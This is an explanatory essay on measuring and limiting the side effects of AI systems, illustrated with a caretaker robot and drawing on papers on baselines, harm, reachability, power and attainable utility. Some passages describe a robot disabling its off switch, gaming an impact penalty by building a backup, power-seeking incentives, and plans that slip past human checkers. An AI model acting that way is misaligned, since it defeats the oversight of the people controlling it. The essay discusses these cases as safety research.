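In a gridworld, doing nothing means staying put. Krakovna and colleagues note that for a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash. A stepwise penalty would then ignore coffee that the car spills on its seats, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Our caretaker robot has a similar problem when it holds the key over the drain. If doing nothing means keeping still, letting go counts as a loss of 8 points for Anna. If it means cutting power to the motors, the hand may open by itself, and then letting go counts as no loss.

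We also have to decide what everyone else would do if the machine did nothing. Arbital credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing a problem that arises when two machines have the same task and each would take over if the other failed. Suppose two robots have orders to clear everything off the loose shelf, including the key. Each calculates that if it stayed still, the other would drop the key, so each gives itself an impact of zero, even though Anna loses 8 points. A machine could even set this up itself by building a backup during one job so that its own impact counts as zero in the next.

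Compared with a world where both robots stay still, their joint impact is 8. But then we have to decide which machines to group together. The loose shelf in the original case plays the same part as the second robot here, and a designer might want to excuse the first robot because of a shelf but not because of another robot.

| What we compare the robot's act with | Anna's loss |
|---|---|
| The key stays on its hook | 8 |
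| The robot does nothing and the shelf falls | 0 |
| The robot does nothing and the shelf has a 90% chance of falling | 0.8 |
| Both robots do nothing and the shelf holds | 8 |

### Did the robot harm Anna?

Philosophers face the same choice when they define harm. On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Anna would have lost the key anyway, so on this account the robot didn't harm her. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. The heart attack seems to have harmed him, although he would have died anyway.

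The account also has trouble with omissions. If Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would otherwise have been, but most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him. Bradley concluded that we should replace the notion of harm with notions that avoid such problems.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep the account but compare the act with a *default action*, which whoever is asking about harm has to choose. In a simple case, the harm done by action a with outcome y is

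h = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here U is the utility function of the person affected, and P(y\* | a, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to y\*, given what actually happened. The sum runs over all possible y\*, and the maximum with zero means that only outcomes better than the actual one add to the harm.

Their medical example shows why it matters to keep harms separate from benefits. Half the patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so the average result is the same. But the treatments differ in harm. If the default is no treatment, the first harms nobody. Half of the patients killed by the second would have lived without treatment, so its expected harm is 0.1 if survival is worth 1.

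If doing nothing is the default, this formula also gives the robot's act a harm of zero, because the shelf would have fallen anyway. Richens and colleagues therefore add a *path-specific* version, which leaves out some of the ways an act makes a difference. The shelf didn't actually drop the key, because the key had already gone. If we hold that fact fixed and take away the robot's act, the key is still on its hook, so the harm is 8.

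Beckers and colleagues fix the comparison with a *default utility* d, which depends on the situation. On their definition, an act a with outcome o harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. u(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default.
2. There is an alternative act a′ and an outcome o′ with u(o′) > u(o), such that doing a rather than a′ caused o rather than o′.

Their definition of causation also lets us keep some facts as they actually were. If Anna's default is 10, the robot harmed her, because she ended up with 2 and would have had 10 if the robot had left the key alone and the shelf hadn't dropped it.

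They call the harm *strict* if, in addition, the alternative wouldn't really have led to something worse. Suppose a self-driving car steers into a fence and injures its driver, Bob, because staying in its lane would have injured him more badly. If those were its only two options, the car harmed Bob, but not strictly. Bob says the car could have warned him and he would have avoided both injuries. If he is right and we count warning him as an option, the harm was strict.

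Both definitions use a utility function, so both define harm by how things go for someone. They differ in who has to make the difficult choices. Richens and colleagues object to Beckers and colleagues' definition with the case of a drowning soldier whose officer doesn't swim out to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer tries, and another will fire if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. Beckers and colleagues' definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, which implies that the officer harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues think the officer only failed to benefit him.

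Ignoring the other threat gives a sensible answer about the key but an odd one about the officer, which is awkward for Beckers and colleagues. Richens and colleagues can get both answers right, but only by deciding case by case which paths to count. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets people tailor the result.

Richens and colleagues reply that some questions about harm have more than one answer. In one of their stories, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops a better thief from stealing two. In another, she shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death. The stories have the same causal structure, but the theft seems to harm Bob and the shot seems not to. They think this is because we are asking about the direct effect of the theft but the overall effect of the shot.

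### Is the choice of baseline a value judgement?

Suppose the robot notices the loose shelf but leaves the key where it is. Under an inaction baseline, its impact is zero by definition. For Richens and colleagues, the harm is zero if the default is doing nothing, and 8 if the default is what a good caretaker would do. For Beckers and colleagues, the harm depends on whether Anna could expect somebody to keep her key safe. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, who relies on tips, but not a waiter in Europe, who doesn't expect any. The act and the money are the same in both cases. These defaults do depend on values, because they depend on what people owe each other.

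Krakovna and colleagues use a more modest baseline. It describes what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor good, and is meant to avoid penalizing an agent for things it didn't cause. A designer can define doing nothing as standing still from the moment the robot is switched on, without knowing anything about Anna. What would have happened to the key is then a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer.

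But the designer still needs a reason to choose that comparison. Someone deciding whether Anna needs a locksmith that evening can ignore the robot, because the key would have gone anyway. Someone trying to stop machines from seizing power should compare the result with a world where all of them stay idle, so that no machine is excused because another would have done it first. That choice reflects what the designer is worried about, but it takes very little knowledge of what other people want, far less than deciding which effects of a cancer cure a machine may undo.

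## Can impact be objective if it depends on goals?

Anna and Bob disagree about whether the key or the beads matter more, but an asteroid hitting the building while they were inside would be a disaster for both. Turner uses an asteroid example to distinguish two kinds of impact. *Value impact* is impact on agents with particular goals. *Objective impact* is impact on agents in a given position that holds for all or nearly all goals they might have.

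In Turner's example, an asteroid strikes Earth. A human on Earth loses everything. So does XYZ, a robot that values only pebbles, if it is visiting Earth, because it can't hoard pebbles if it's destroyed. A human who is safe on XYZ's home planet would still feel the loss of everyone on Earth, but XYZ wouldn't mind if it were at home. The strike therefore has an objective impact on agents who are on Earth and a value impact on humans elsewhere.

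An objective impact needn't affect everyone. If someone finds $100, the money helps them with almost anything they might want, but it does nothing for people in other galaxies. Many events have both an objective impact and a value impact. Someone who gets a promotion may care about the new position for its own sake, which is a value impact, while the extra pay is an objective impact because it would be useful to almost anyone.

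One reader of Turner's series suggested an intermediate case, a non-transferable $100 gift voucher for one chain of shops. Another asked where to draw the line between the two kinds of impact. Turner replied that he didn't need an exact line, because any natural event affects either a very small or a very large share of possible agents. The voucher makes this doubtful, because it is useful for more goals than a pebble but fewer than cash. It seems better to treat objectivity as a matter of degree.

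### Who wouldn't mind the asteroid?

Someone who thinks every outcome is equally good loses nothing when the asteroid hits, because their attainable utility is the same before and after. Turner accepts this exception but replies that humans aren't like that, that we are unlikely to build such agents because they wouldn't do much, and that they make up a tiny share of possible agents by any reasonable way of counting.

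Agents with strong preferences can be exceptions too. If someone on Earth cares only about how many stars there are in a galaxy nobody can reach, the asteroid doesn't change what they can hope for. Someone who wants Earth to be lifeless gains from the strike. We can still call that a large impact if we count gains as well as losses, but the person who cares about distant stars remains an exception.

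So whether the asteroid matters to "nearly all" agents depends on which goals we consider and how much weight we give each one. Researchers have proposed several measures that make these choices explicit.

### Averaging over possible goals

Relative reachability treats being in each state of the world as a possible goal. Krakovna and colleagues first define how easily an agent in state x can reach state y:

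R(x; y) = max over π of E[ γᴺ ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y by following policy π. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. If γ is 1, delays don't matter, and R is the probability that the agent can ever get there. The measure then averages the losses over all states y in the set S:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

where s is the state after the action and s′ is the baseline.

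In the caretaker's building, the robot can reach only 2 of its 20 states after rearranging the beads, so that action scores 0.9. It can reach 10 after dropping the key, so that action scores 0.5. But if all we record about the beads in the same building is whether they are in their original order, there are only four states, each action puts two of them out of reach, and both actions score 0.5.

People often care much more about reaching some states than others, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. But no weights on single states can match Anna's view that rearranging the beads has no impact. Whichever new arrangement the robot chooses, it can no longer reach any state with a different one. The action scores zero only if all those states have a weight of zero. For this to hold for each of the nine arrangements the robot could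 choose, every state in the building would need a weight of zero. Anna is happy with any of the ten states in which the key is at hand.

The attainable utility measure can represent a goal like hers, because it uses a set ℛ of reward functions in place of single states:

d = (1/|ℛ|) Σ | V_r(s′) − V_r(s) |

V_r is the most reward the agent could get if r were its reward function, and r can give the same reward to all ten states with the key. We can also put people's attainable utilities into this formula. If we average over Anna and Bob, rearranging the beads scores (0 + 8)/2 = 4, and dropping the key scores (8 + 0)/2 = 4. If nine people share Anna's preferences and one shares Bob's, rearranging the beads scores 0.8 and dropping the key scores 7.2.

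Krakovna and colleagues write both measures as cases of one formula:

d = Σ w_x f( V_x(s′) − V_x(s) )

Each x is a possible source of value, w_x is its weight, and f turns a difference into a score. For relative reachability, x ranges over states and f counts only losses. For attainable utility, x ranges over reward functions and f counts changes in either direction. The choice of f can matter as much as the weights. Suppose the robot built Anna a better workshop and raised her attainable utility from 10 to 18. That would score as much as losing her key if f counts gains, and zero if f counts only losses.

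### Power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They start with the value an agent could get by acting optimally, averaged over a probability distribution of reward functions. They then subtract the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't control, and rescale the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

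POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

In this formula R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and E averages over the reward functions.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers gets the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3. With n states to choose from, the average is n/(n + 1).

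The caretaker robot therefore starts with a power of 20/21, about 0.952. Rearranging the beads reduces this to 2/3, a loss of 0.286. Dropping the key reduces it to 10/11, a loss of 0.043. If we distinguish just two arrangements of the beads, either action reduces its power from 4/5 to 2/3.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that power depends on the distribution of goals. If the only goal we consider is to be in a certain dead end, an agent already there has as much power as possible. They respond by taking any distribution and considering every way to reassign its rewards among the states. They prove that if one state offers a copy of a second state's options, and perhaps more, then at least as many reassignments give the first state more power than the second as give it less. They compare this to a vote that the first state always wins or ties.

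We can hold this vote in the caretaker's building with the 20 goals that each give a reward of 1 for one state and 0 for the others. For nine of these goals, the robot has more power after dropping the key than after rearranging the beads. For one it has less, and the other ten are ties. The vote is therefore 9 to 1 that rearranging the beads reduces the robot's power more.

This result supports Turner's view of the asteroid. If death is a single state that nobody can leave, and the living can reach many lasting states, then most reassignments of rewards favour staying alive. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few resemble the game's score.

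Anna would still disagree with the 9 to 1 vote about the beads. If we treat the nine new arrangements as one, the vote becomes 1 to 1, with two ties. Turner and colleagues also note that their vote counts every reassignment equally, although some may be much more likely than others to be someone's actual goals. The proofs apply to agents that act optimally in worlds with finitely many states.

### Influence without goals

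One way to avoid choosing goals is to measure how much an agent can influence the world, whether or not anybody wants the results. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to this approach, defines an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to what it later senses:

𝔈 = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

I(A; S) is the mutual information between the action A and the later sensation S, which is the number of bits you learn about one by knowing the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment measures potential influence, which an agent can have without using.

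If chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can bring about and tell apart. The robot starts with log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits. Rearranging the beads leaves it with 1 bit, a loss of about 3.32, while dropping the key leaves it with about 3.32 bits, a loss of 1. But if its sensors can't detect the order of the beads, it starts with only 1 bit, which it keeps if it rearranges the beads and loses if it drops the key. Dropping the key then counts as the larger impact, as it does for Anna.

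*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes "objective" empowerment, calculated from how the world really responds to an agent's actions, from "subjective" empowerment, calculated from how the agent believes it responds. Neither depends on what the agent wants. Turner uses "objective" in a different sense. When the key is gone and Anna hasn't noticed, only her objective empowerment has fallen.

A measure of impact that ignores goals can miss changes that matter to someone. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent's empowerment can stay the same when it loses one option and gains another. If Anna lost the workshop key and found the key to an empty cupboard, she could still open one door, but she would be much worse off.

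*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a more extreme case. A person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. One machine gives them a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the goals. At each step they can flip one switch or leave the board alone, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Another machine lets them achieve whichever goal they like, at any of the three steps. That makes only 13 histories, including the one where they never act, or about 3.7 bits. The board scores more than 5 bits higher on empowerment, even though it is useless for the person's goals. Anna would likewise find a machine useless if it let her rearrange beads all day but kept her out of the workshop.

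Adding goals to an information measure doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also study how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Suppose a person has one of two goals, and each goal has a button that works 90% of the time. The observer learns 0.9 bits on average. If someone secretly swaps the wires and the person keeps pressing the same buttons, the observer can still learn 0.9 bits, but the person's chance of getting what they want falls from 90% to zero.

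The three kinds of measure still have a lot in common. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a person who is good at attaining their goals must reveal a certain amount about them, and that nobody can reveal more than their empowerment allows. In a simulation of 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, the state with the most empowerment also revealed the most about goals in 57.8% of environments. In 41.8%, the state that revealed the most also had the highest score based on attaining goals. Picking a state at random would match only 2% of the time. But every outcome in the simulation was somebody's possible goal, which rules out useless switches.

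### Does every change affect somebody else's goal?

When Turner first proposed measuring impact by attainable utility, he proved a theorem he called "no free attainable utility". If an action changes how well an agent could achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, then it also changes how well the agent could achieve some other goal. This seems to support objective impact, because no action can affect one goal alone.

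The theorem is false if we consider only Anna's and Bob's goals, because dropping the key lowers Anna's attainable utility and leaves Bob's unchanged. Turner's proof covers every utility function that a computer could calculate from an agent's history of actions and observations, as long as its values lie between 0 and 1 and it assigns 0 to an agent that has been shut down. He argues that if an action makes some valuable observation more likely, it must also help with other goals for which that observation is valuable.

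An even shorter proof works for this class. Halving all the values of any utility function u gives a different function in the same class. Its attainable utility is always half that of u, so it changes whenever that of u does. If losing the key lowers Anna's attainable utility by 8 points, it lowers that of someone with the halved function by 4.

But the halved function represents the same preferences as the original. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an action must affect anyone who wants something different, or that it affects many goals. The theorem is mainly useful for designing penalties. If a penalty covers this whole class, an agent can't improve its prospects without changing something the penalty measures, though the size of the penalty depends on the weights.

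### Measuring people's power

The robot can lock the workshop key in its own storage compartment without losing any options, since it can take the key out again. But Anna loses access to the workshop, just as she would if the key were down the drain. Some researchers therefore want to measure the power of the people a machine affects rather than the machine's own power.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure that roughly counts how many goals a person can freely choose to achieve. The measure covers a wide range of possible goals, so the machine doesn't need information or guesses about what the person currently wants. Each goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which Anna is in the workshop. Using sets avoids the problem that relative reachability had with Anna's preferences.

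The measure takes the probability C_g that the person would achieve goal g if they pursued it, and combines the probabilities as

I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

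*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives this formula from a list of conditions and one simplifying choice about how to discount delays. Every state must belong to at least one possible goal. The measure must treat all goals alike, whatever they are about. Adding a goal that the person has no chance of achieving must not change the measure's value, and making a likely goal likelier at the expense of an unlikely one must increase it. Together with a few further conditions, these require the measure to be a logarithm of a sum of powers of the C_g.

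Suppose Anna has two possible goals for the afternoon, to spend it in the workshop or elsewhere. With the key she can do either and has 1 bit of power, and without it she has none. If the robot hides the key behind a loose brick and Anna has a 10% chance of finding it, she has log₂(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.014 bits. Heitzig and Potham get this sensible result because C_g depends on a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes.

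The measure misses the 8 points Bob loses because it treats his possible goals alike. Suppose he has two possible goals: that the beads stay in their original order, and that they don't. He can't touch the beads, so at first he is certain to get the first goal and has no chance of the second, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. After the robot rearranges the beads, the probabilities swap and he still has 0 bits.

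Someone also has to choose the list of goals. If we replace Anna's workshop goal with ten goals, one for each thing she could make there, she loses log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits, when she loses the key, instead of 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham avoid making every state a goal partly because the results would then depend too much on how finely the machine's model divides the world. They hope to derive typical human goals from language models and statistical data, so that the machine won't need information about each individual. In their 2026 paper, they leave testing the approach to a companion paper.

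Combining several people's power involves another choice. The 2026 formula is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people. With ξ = 1, two people who have 1 bit each give P = 0. If one has 2 bits and the other has none, P falls to about −0.32, although the total number of bits is the same. Heitzig and Potham choose a formula that favours equality because their main worry is that machines will disempower people. Probabilities at least put everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, which avoids the problem of comparing Anna's points with Bob's. But the decision to favour equality is an ethical one.

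### Are some weightings better than others?

| Measure | Rearranging the beads | Dropping the key |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, 20 states | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Relative reachability, 4 states | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Robot's loss of power, 20 states | 0.286 | 0.043 |
| Robot's loss of empowerment in bits, 20 states | 3.32 | 1 |
| Average change for one Anna and one Bob | 4 | 4 |
| Average change for nine Annas and one Bob | 0.8 | 7.2 |

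All of these measures can be calculated without knowing the robot's own goal, but they rank the actions differently. An impact is objective only relative to a set of goals and a way of weighting them. Empowerment depends on the same kind of choice, because it counts the results that an agent can tell apart.

Some comparisons of impact don't depend on how we weight the goals. If one action leaves every goal at least as hard to achieve as another action does, it scores at least as high on any measure that adds up losses. Dropping the key and rearranging the beads has at least as much impact as doing either alone, however much we care about Anna or Bob. The asteroid's impact is large under almost any weights, because death rules out so many goals that we would have to put nearly all the weight on a few strange ones to make it look small. The weights matter most when two actions affect different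 goals, as with the beads and the key.

For those cases, Turner suggested weighting utility functions by simplicity. Each function gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of a program that computes it, so a function that needs 10 more bits counts for about a thousandth as much. He reasons that if we can see an event is important without relying on complicated values, our reason must be fairly simple and should also apply to many other simple goals.

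This is less arbitrary than counting every state equally, but the result depends on what the program can refer to. Specifying one order of 1,000 distinct beads can take about 8,500 bits, which would give Bob's goal almost no weight, but the description becomes short enough to matter if the program can refer to "the order the beads are in now". Simplicity also seems a poor guide to how much we should care about a goal, since what people want from their friends or their work is rarely simple.

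We could instead weight goals by how common they are. If nine of the ten people who use the building want the workshop, there is good reason to give that goal nine times the weight of Bob's. A designer could find this out with a survey, without knowing which person wants what. This weighting isn't arbitrary, but it depends on what people care about. If eight people like Bob replaced eight people like Anna, the beads would score 7.2 and dropping the key 0.8, although the robot's actions would have the same physical effects.

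## Can a machine limit its impact without being taught human values?

Designers could learn how much weight to give the key by surveying the people who use the building, but only if they remembered to ask about it. If the questions cover the key and the beads but not the fire door, the robot can wedge the fire door shut without penalty. A better safeguard would also protect things that nobody thought to ask about.

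### Is "big" easier to learn than "important"?

Yudkowsky hopes that "few side effects" has a simple core, and Arbital describes two ways this could work out. Someone might find a formal definition of low impact that holds up after other people have spent a few years looking for flaws in it. Or designers might train a machine to make low-impact plans without a definition, which Yudkowsky finds much more nerve-racking.

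He thinks a measure of impact could be useful even if it can't tell welcome effects from unwelcome ones. People could list the few large effects they want from a cancer cure, such as patients feeling healthier and more people being alive, and the machine could keep all its other effects to a minimum. It could also sort the effects of a plan by size and show the largest to its operators.

In the comments under the Arbital page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that Yudkowsky was arguing against a straw alternative, because nobody has to write out a list of forbidden effects. A machine could instead predict whether a person would call a change problematic if asked, and avoid the change if the answer might be yes. Even if the machine could learn what makes a change big but not what makes it important, it could use size as evidence of importance. If 1% of big changes are important,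 a reasonable learner that recognizes big changes will predict importance at least as well as one that gives each of them a 1% chance of being important. Christiano concluded that this approach should work at least as well as teaching the machine a measure of impact first. He also doubted that low impact has a clean theoretical definition.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never assumed an explicit list. He worried that the teaching would fail, partly because people can check only a limited number of items. He imagined ten checkers who could each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, a total of 440. If the machine ranked a catastrophic change as the thousandth most worrying item, nobody would look at it.

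Suppose the machine proposes 1,000 big changes a day and gives each the same 1% chance of being important. About 10 are important, and checkers who look at a random 440 will see only four or five of those. The designers could forbid every change that nobody has checked, but that would block more than half the machine's work. This is a problem for Christiano's proposal, but measuring the size of changes instead would leave the checkers with the same 1,000 changes.

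Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree more deeply about what happens as machines become more capable. Christiano said he had in mind a shift from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter one with cleverer plans, some of which it might choose partly because they look harmless. Yudkowsky compared a safeguard that designers have trained but don't understand to a neural network that the right pattern of static can fool. Such a safeguard might fail in some strange case as soon as the machine has new options. If designers understood the core of low impact, they could check whether the machine had learned it.

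That is a good reason to look for a definition, but a definition can fail in strange cases too. Suppose a safeguard wrongly approves one harmful plan in 100,000. If a machine considers ten million harmful plans, the safeguard will approve about 100 of them, whether its mistakes come from a formula or from training data. The advantage of a formula is that people can look for its mistakes on paper before anyone builds the machine, as they did with the early proposals for measuring changes in the world.

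### A penalty made from arbitrary goals

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a method for limiting impact, called *attainable utility preservation*, that requires neither a definition of a big change nor a prediction of what people will object to. The paper treats designing a machine as a game with many rounds, in which the designers give the machine a reward function, see what it does, and correct their mistakes. But correcting a factory robot's reward function won't repair expensive equipment it has already broken. The robot should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct goal, even though nobody has managed to write that goal down yet.

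The method is a bet that goals which seem unrelated often depend on the same things. Someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, wherever they might have wanted to fly. Broken factory equipment makes it harder to produce many kinds of widget. So if a robot preserves its ability to achieve various arbitrary goals, it will often preserve its ability to achieve the correct one. The designers choose some *auxiliary goals*, which the robot doesn't have to pursue, and use them to calculate a penalty:

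PENALTY(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the robot could expect to earn under auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then did its best to achieve that goal, and ∅ is the null action. The robot's reward becomes

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the reward for its task and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. SCALE(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), or everything the robot could earn under the auxiliary goals if it did nothing first. Dividing by it means that measuring all the auxiliary rewards in larger units makes no difference.

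Suppose the caretaker robot has two auxiliary goals. One is to build a stool in the workshop, which is worth 10 with the key and 2 without it. The other is to put the beads in order of colour, which is worth 8 if done and 0 if not. If we ignore delays, the scale is 10 + 8 = 18. Dropping the key lowers the value of the first goal by 8 and doesn't affect the second, so the ratio is 8/18, or about 0.44. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is about 0.3, so the robot won't drop the key to gain 0.2 on its task. Nobody has told the robot about Anna, but building a stool requires the same key that she needs.

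If the robot puts the beads in colour order, it achieves its second auxiliary goal, which it could also have done later. That goal is worth 8 either way, so the penalty is zero, even though Bob loses 8 points. The robot would incur a penalty if it had a third auxiliary goal that favoured a different order. The more varied the auxiliary goals are, the more likely it is that one of them depends on something Bob cares about.

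The penalty counts gains as well as losses in the robot's ability to achieve different goals, even though nobody minds if it gets better at achieving the correct one. Designers need to be able to switch the robot off, and a penalty that counted only losses would not discourage it from disabling its off switch. Disabling the switch is a gain under almost every goal, because a robot that is off can't achieve anything.

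Even then, looking one step ahead isn't enough. Suppose the robot gets an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step it stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996, and has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it disables the switch now, it can expect a total of 250. If it waits, it can still disable the switch at the next step and expect 249, so the penalty for acting now is only 1. The penalty rises to about 250 if the robot compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing at both steps and being turned off, but it needs inaction rollouts to make that comparison.

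### Random goals in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, each of which could lead the agent to make a different mistake. The agent can push a crate into a corner permanently, bump into someone pacing back and forth, disable its off switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back on the belt to break, or stop a pallet on its way to a person.

In each trial, the agent had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. It explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then spent 2,000 episodes mostly taking the best action it had found. The researchers scored it on a hidden measure that was not one of the auxiliary goals, with 1 point for completing the task and −2 for causing the side effect.

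| Version of the agent | Worlds where it failed |
|---|---|
| Full method, planning with a perfect model | None |
| No penalty | Crate, pacing person, off switch |
| Penalty that looks only one step ahead | Off switch |
| Penalty that counts only losses | Off switch |
| Penalty with the starting-state baseline | Off switch, pallet |
| Penalty with the inaction baseline | Vase |
| Relative reachability | Off switch, vase |

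In the crate world, five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues argue that if the values of different goals were unrelated, they would have needed an enormous number to find one that resembled "don't have side effects". The result supports their assumption that these values are related, but the worlds have only a few dozen states. When a world contains little besides an agent and a crate, almost any random goal will depend on where the crate is.

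The results also don't show that attainable utility is a better measure than reachability. Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also have passed all five tests if it had used their baseline and penalized gains as well as losses.

The choice of λ also matters because reaching the goal in these worlds ends the episode, after which the agent can't earn anything under any auxiliary goal. Finishing therefore counts as losing all auxiliary reward, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent's net reward is 1 − λ. With λ = 0.67 it gets 0.33, and if λ is more than 1 it never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if useful behaviour appears before harmful behaviour does.

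### Objective, safe and useful

The AI researcher Rohin Shah has claimed that it is hard for an impact measure to be objective, safe and useful at once. An objective measure doesn't depend on human values, a safe one rules out catastrophic plans, and a useful one still lets the machine do worthwhile work.

If the auxiliary goals are the random ones that measured the caretaker robot's power, dropping the key reduces that power by 1/22, or about 4.5%, while rearranging the beads reduces it by 30%. Suppose one robot's job is to rearrange the beads, which is worth 0.5, and another robot in an identical building could gain 0.1 by dropping the key. To stop the second robot, λ/22 must be more than 0.1, so λ must be above 2.2. To let the first robot do its job, 0.3λ must be less than 0.5, so λ must be below about 1.67. No single λ does both. We could add more auxiliary goals that depend on the key,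 but we would be adding them because people like Anna need it.

Krakovna has a similar worry about larger worlds, where she expects things like air molecules to dominate a value-neutral measure. If we gave a random reward to every complete state of a real room, the rewards would depend almost entirely on the air, because there are vastly more ways to arrange the air than the furniture. Someone has to tell the machine to ignore the air, which takes some knowledge of what people care about, but much less than a full account of human values. Shah's three aims may therefore be easier to reconcile if a measure only has to be nearly objective.

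### One arbitrary goal in a large world

A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in worlds with billions of states. They used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid creating and destroying cells, and earns points for building grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which don't affect its reward. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have been without the agent's interference.

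There were too many states for the agent to learn what it could achieve if each one had its own random reward. Instead, the researchers trained a neural network on 100,000 steps of random exploration to compress what the agent saw into a single number. The agent's only auxiliary goal was to make that number as high as possible. It practised this for a million steps, then spent most of the remaining 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty.

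| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, even one meaningless goal helped. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. But four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, whereas more goals had meant fewer side effects in the gridworlds. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. They tested most of the agents on the same levels used for training. In a further test where every episode used a new level, a version whose network produced 16 numbers instead of one still showed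 promise.

They compared the method with a simple world-state penalty, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. When new cells appeared at random, this agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. In the other three tasks, where little changed unless the agent changed it, the simple penalty protected the green patterns well, and in two of those tasks it did better than attainable utility preservation. The agent also earned less reward in all three, partly because it was penalized for moving a crate it could easily put back.

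These results favour attainable utility when the world changes by itself, and otherwise show a trade-off between protecting the patterns and completing the task. The researchers had already decided that the green cells were the ones that mattered, and in worlds that don't change by themselves, any penalty on changing cells will tend to protect them.

The penalty measures what the agent can achieve, and relies on this being a good substitute for what people can achieve. It would therefore barely increase if the caretaker robot locked Anna's key in its own storage compartment. SafeLife also leaves this assumption untested, because nobody else in the game needs anything. Testing it would require a second agent whose options can shrink while the first agent's stay the same.

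### Keeping the next job possible

The paper on future tasks by Krakovna and colleagues gives a reason for preserving a machine's abilities that doesn't rely on arbitrary goals. People will probably want the machine to do something else later in the same place. If it breaks a vase today, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow. They therefore add a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks:

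r = β D(s) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do that task from state s, discounted for delay. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that, and β sets the weight given to future tasks.

In their experiments, every state is an equally likely future goal. This gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability in worlds without randomness, once they add the baseline that stops it from interfering. But F is also a forecast, so designers could base it on evidence. Suppose nine out of ten jobs people gave the caretaker robot last year required the workshop, and it can do all the jobs while it has the key. Dropping the key would then lower the sum from 1 to 0.1. Basing F on those jobs would protect Anna, but Bob might still lose out, because he wants the beads left alone and may never ask the robot to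 do anything with them.

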